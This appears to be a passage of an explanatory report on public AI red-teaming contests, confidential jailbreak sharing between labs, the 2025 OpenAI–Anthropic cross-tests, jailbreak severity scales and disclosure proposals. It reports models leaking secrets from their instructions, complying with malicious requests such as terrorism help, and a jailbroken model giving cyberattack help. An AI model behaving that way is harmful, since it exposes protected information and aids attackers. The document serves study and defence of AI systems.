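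By December 2026 Gray Swan had run 19 contests, recorded 8.5 million conversations and paid out more than $1 million in prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. Anyone may reuse the charts and the data behind them under a CC BY 4.0 license. The tracker shows, for example, that attacks seeking help with chemical weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 1.4% of attempts. Like MLCommons, Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private, so other labs can see the scores but can't run the attacks themselves.

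### Promised results that are missing

In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in gpt-oss, its two models with public weights. Experts from OpenAI and other labs were to judge the entries. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) promised a report and an open evaluation dataset based on the confirmed findings, so that others could benefit immediately. The contest drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

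OpenAI's gpt-oss safety evaluation competition ended with an online workshop where 15 teams presented their work. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner's account as a participant, mentions no dataset. There is no sign that OpenAI had released the report or the dataset by December 2026. Some teams published their own write-ups, and one included code and a finding that also held for another OpenAI model. But a second lab would have to collect these write-ups one by one and check them itself.

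The US government's 2024 exercise left even less behind. It began with an online round for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel guide and spoilers from a film and TV assistant. That October, some of the best scorers attacked systems from four companies at a security conference in Virginia. They found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

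One participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group's report on those flaws never came out, and hinted that the change of government in January 2025 was the reason. In November 2025, NIST published a different report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method of the wider pilot that tested seven applications from five organizations. The two reports are easy to confuse because both exercises belonged to the same program.

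### Theater or useful breadth

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues ask in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) whether red-teaming is "security theater", a show of testing that reassures people without making anything safer. The 2023 event did have an element of show. The director of the White House science office spent an hour there trying the challenges and talking to students.

"AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", a section of DEF CON's own almanac, argues that a collection of great hacks hasn't made systems secure. Cattell, who ran both DEF CON events, writes in it that the public can't properly red-team a model if its documentation doesn't explain what the model is supposed to do. That's a fair criticism, because graders can't agree on what counts as a flaw without knowing the intended behavior. He would prefer permanent programs for reporting flaws, like those for ordinary software.

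The organizers' best argument for public exercises is that a lab's own testers look for the harms they already have in mind. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that members of the public know local norms that a lab's staff may miss. They add that joint exercises help smaller companies that couldn't otherwise afford such tests. They aren't neutral, since several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which helped run the exercises they assess.

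The 2023 event supports them only in part. The grading problems at Howard show that one person's background isn't enough, but a mixed crowd doesn't automatically test a wide range of harms. At DEF CON, the credit card, arithmetic and network security challenges drew 31% of the conversations, while the challenge about differences between languages drew 2.4% and the one about models overcorrecting for minority groups drew 1.1%.

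Singapore got around this by focusing its exercise entirely on language and culture. In late 2024, more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for bias in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Kennedy and colleagues say the results provided useful data for building new benchmarks.

A broad exercise is still open to the complaint that nobody has to act on the results. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) treats acting on findings as a separate task from organizing public participation. The 2023 agreement set a date for disclosure, while the 2024 rules required the developer to accept or reject each report. Reviewing every report was manageable with one open model and fewer than 500 people. Eight labs would need far more staff to answer 6,384 submissions in the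 same way.

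## Exchanging attacks, tests and findings between labs

Labs can also work with one another directly, without involving the public. Their main ongoing channel is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), where exchanges are confidential. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and published what they had found in each other's models. Proposals made since mid-2026 would set common rules for reporting and rating flaws, and some of these proposals would let outsiders see far more.

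### Confidential sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) launched in July 2023, five months after the Hugging Face post, with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. An information-sharing agreement took another 20 months. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, FMF staff spent the last year of that time working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the firms could share and what legal protection they needed. Meanwhile, the FMF tried out some briefings. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the FMF helped notify researchers at other firms.

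All the members signed the agreement in March 2025. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people who try to break into or manipulate models, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Suppose a lab finds a jailbreak that gets its model to help with a biological weapon. The jailbreak is a flaw, a group that has tried to use it is a threat, and the model's ability to help is a capability of concern.

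The agreement covers only major risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It probably wouldn't cover a jailbreak that produced hate speech or bad tax advice.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared information of the agreed kinds by February 2026, including "jailbreak repositories". These repositories may be the leading labs' closest equivalent to the open datasets called for in the 2023 post, though they aren't open. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose.

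Competition law is one reason for the formality. Rivals who share information about their products can be suspected of coordinating in other ways, such as agreeing to delay a release. The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements comply with antitrust law and protect members' intellectual property. But its director still asked Congress in June 2026 for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

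The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A firm that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety and intends to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). These conditions make it easier for members to trust one another, but they exclude small labs and labs with poor safety records, which probably have the most to learn.

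In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, gave the four Frontier Model Forum (FMF) members it covered between C+ and D+ for risk assessment. The five companies outside the FMF (xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) got a D- or an F. The FMF said in February that it would try sharing with other frontier companies, but its *Publications* page listed no announcement of such a trial through July 2026.

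Outsiders can't tell how much the members share. The FMF doesn't say how many jailbreaks its repository holds, how often members add to it, which firms contribute, or whether anyone has fixed a model because of what another lab sent. Sharing is voluntary, so a member might take more than it gives. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of implementation and use unclear, and the 2026 update clarified only some of them.

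But a low count wouldn't prove that the exchange had failed, because one new universal jailbreak with a tested fix could be more useful than thousands of old prompts. Meserole argues that such channels should favor information people can act on over volume.

Sharing between labs doesn't replace formal reports to a government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats the two as separate tools and warns that confusing them can produce rules too broad to act on.

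### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. Both published their results on August 27. Because each lab ran its own tests, neither had to share its full collection of attacks.

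OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through a public API, the connection that outside software uses. Both labs relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that they would not interfere with the tests. The results therefore reflect how the labs had trained the models more than what an attacker would have met in the finished products.

In some of OpenAI's tests, as in the contest at SaTML, the model's instructions contained a secret and a user tried to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on the simpler version. In another case, Opus 4 recognized the trick and reasoned that it should refuse, but then gave the password away while explaining that the user's message didn't match it.

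OpenAI also tested 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in roughly 20 ways. All the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted well, and o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. The Claude models had the most trouble with harmful requests reworded as questions about history.

Reasoning didn't always help. When OpenAI told the models to act as math tutors and never give away an answer, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Opus 4 with it.

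Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were the most likely to comply with malicious requests, such as help with terrorist attacks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. The Claude models and o3 resisted more often. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

### Why the scores don't rank the labs

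After reading many of the replies, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on the disguised questions. In one example, a landlord wanted an innocent-sounding way to turn away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused and then listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, while Opus 4 listed lawful criteria without refusing first. The grader passed Sonnet and failed Opus, although neither had helped the landlord discriminate.

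Such mistakes have a larger effect on the score under OpenAI's method, because it averages only the most harmful 10% of results. Suppose a model faces 1,200 attempts and really fails 12. It has resisted 108 of the worst 120, so it scores 0.90. If the grader wrongly fails another 24 replies, the score drops to 0.70. If the score were averaged over all 1,200 attempts, the same mistakes would lower it only from 0.99 to 0.97.

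Attacks that red-teamers developed on one lab's models can also skew a comparison against that lab. OpenAI had a set of conversations in which users talk a model out of its instructions. People had found these attacks by working on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word on other models. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, which OpenAI said was to be expected with attacks aimed at its own models.

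For example, suppose models A and B each have 100 weaknesses, 30 of which they share. Testers find 50 of A's weaknesses and replay those attacks on B, where about 15 succeed. A has failed all 50 tests and B only 30% of them, although the two models are equally weak. If A's lab then fixes all 50 weaknesses, A passes every test and B looks worse. B's lab can still use the 15 successful attacks to repair its model, but the failure rates can't be used to judge which model is safer.

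The labs learned from each other's choice of tests as well as from the scores. Anthropic's tests included whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which OpenAI said went beyond the areas it prioritized internally. Anthropic argued that no team can explore every useful test design alone, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. The 2023 post made much the same point about attacks.

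OpenAI described the exercise as a pilot and said that more standardized testing software would make later rounds easier. It's unclear whether there has been a later round. Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, though both companies said this was unrelated to the exercise.

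### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Labs that exchange jailbreaks need a way to agree on which ones are urgent. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, reportedly because a jailbreak got it to give some help with cyberattacks. When the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with partners in Project Glasswing, its program for using AI to find and fix software flaws.

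The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | It gives them nothing new | It produces expert-level work with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
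| Ease of weaponization | How easily someone who knows the technique can mount an attack | The user needs skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Anthropic adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 regardless of the other axes. Reviewers can raise the level afterward, for example when a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it.

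Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would rate 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and attackers would gain nothing.

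Labs that pool jailbreaks would therefore have to update their ratings. A jailbreak's rating can also fall because another company's safeguards are weak. If a rival's public model gives the same help without a jailbreak, breaking a well-protected model adds little to what attackers can already do. Such ratings are a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a low rating doesn't mean the help is harmless.

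Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's idea with CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. In November 2026, the FMF also proposed a CVSS-style system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the system rates capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes.

A third scale was already in use at the security company 0DIN. According to its *JEF framework expansion*, 0DIN scores hundreds of reports a month with the scale and has connected it to the open-source testing tools garak and PyRIT. With three scales available, two labs can still rate the same jailbreak differently.

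### Secrecy agreements and the case for a clearinghouse

A common scale only helps if people can report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many labs have no proper channel for reports. Labs that do have one usually require a secrecy agreement, and they judge severity themselves by rules they don't publish. Both men have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several labs.

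They describe these routes for outsiders as of August 2026:

| Lab | How to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5 only) | An open program that pays nothing | No secrecy agreement; the reporter coordinates publication with Anthropic and may tell other labs |
| Anthropic, CBRN | A bug bounty, which pays accepted applicants for flaws | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
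| OpenAI, CBRN | A bug bounty for accepted applicants | The agreement covers prompts, replies and findings |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No guarantee of a response |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | None stated |

When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, he got only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Meta's program excludes jailbreaks, but the Future of Life Institute says Meta has bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks.

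Secrecy agreements can prevent sharing. If a jailbreak works on models from three labs, a researcher who reports it to one under such an agreement may not be free to warn the other two. The first lab can then fix its model while the others remain exposed.

Labs have good reasons for confidentiality. An attacker who learns of a jailbreak before the fix can use it, and the prompts and replies may contain dangerous instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. A software company can often remove a flaw completely, but Timm and colleagues found that someone can rebuild a patched jailbreak in a new form, so a detailed account could help attackers even after a fix. Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure program, saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

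Labs also have more self-interested reasons for withholding findings. A universal jailbreak is embarrassing, and a written record of it could help someone who later sues the company. Neither reason justifies not telling other labs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want secrecy agreements to cover only full prompts and harmful replies. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected labs sooner. This is coordinated disclosure, in which affected companies learn of a flaw before the public does. It is a reasonable compromise, because other labs need the details of a jailbreak to test their own models and the public usually doesn't need them.

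They also propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports year-round, rate them on one scale and tell every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the agreed delay, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the labs pay into, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. The FMF's published accounts contain no such figures.

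Proposals for a clearinghouse are based on CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and labs can choose not to respond to the reports. A clearinghouse would hold many labs' unfixed jailbreaks in one place, where a single leak could expose them all, so it would need security at least as good as the labs' own.

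### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Kitson (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that Lehane considered this more important than first obtaining an antitrust exemption. Kitson doesn't say whether the labs exchanged jailbreaks, test results or anything else about red-teaming.

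A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It had reportedly become part of a defense bill, but Kitson thought AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

The three companies also want to set up a standards body for AI safety, without government oversight. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By OpenAI's account, the companies had already begun cooperating.
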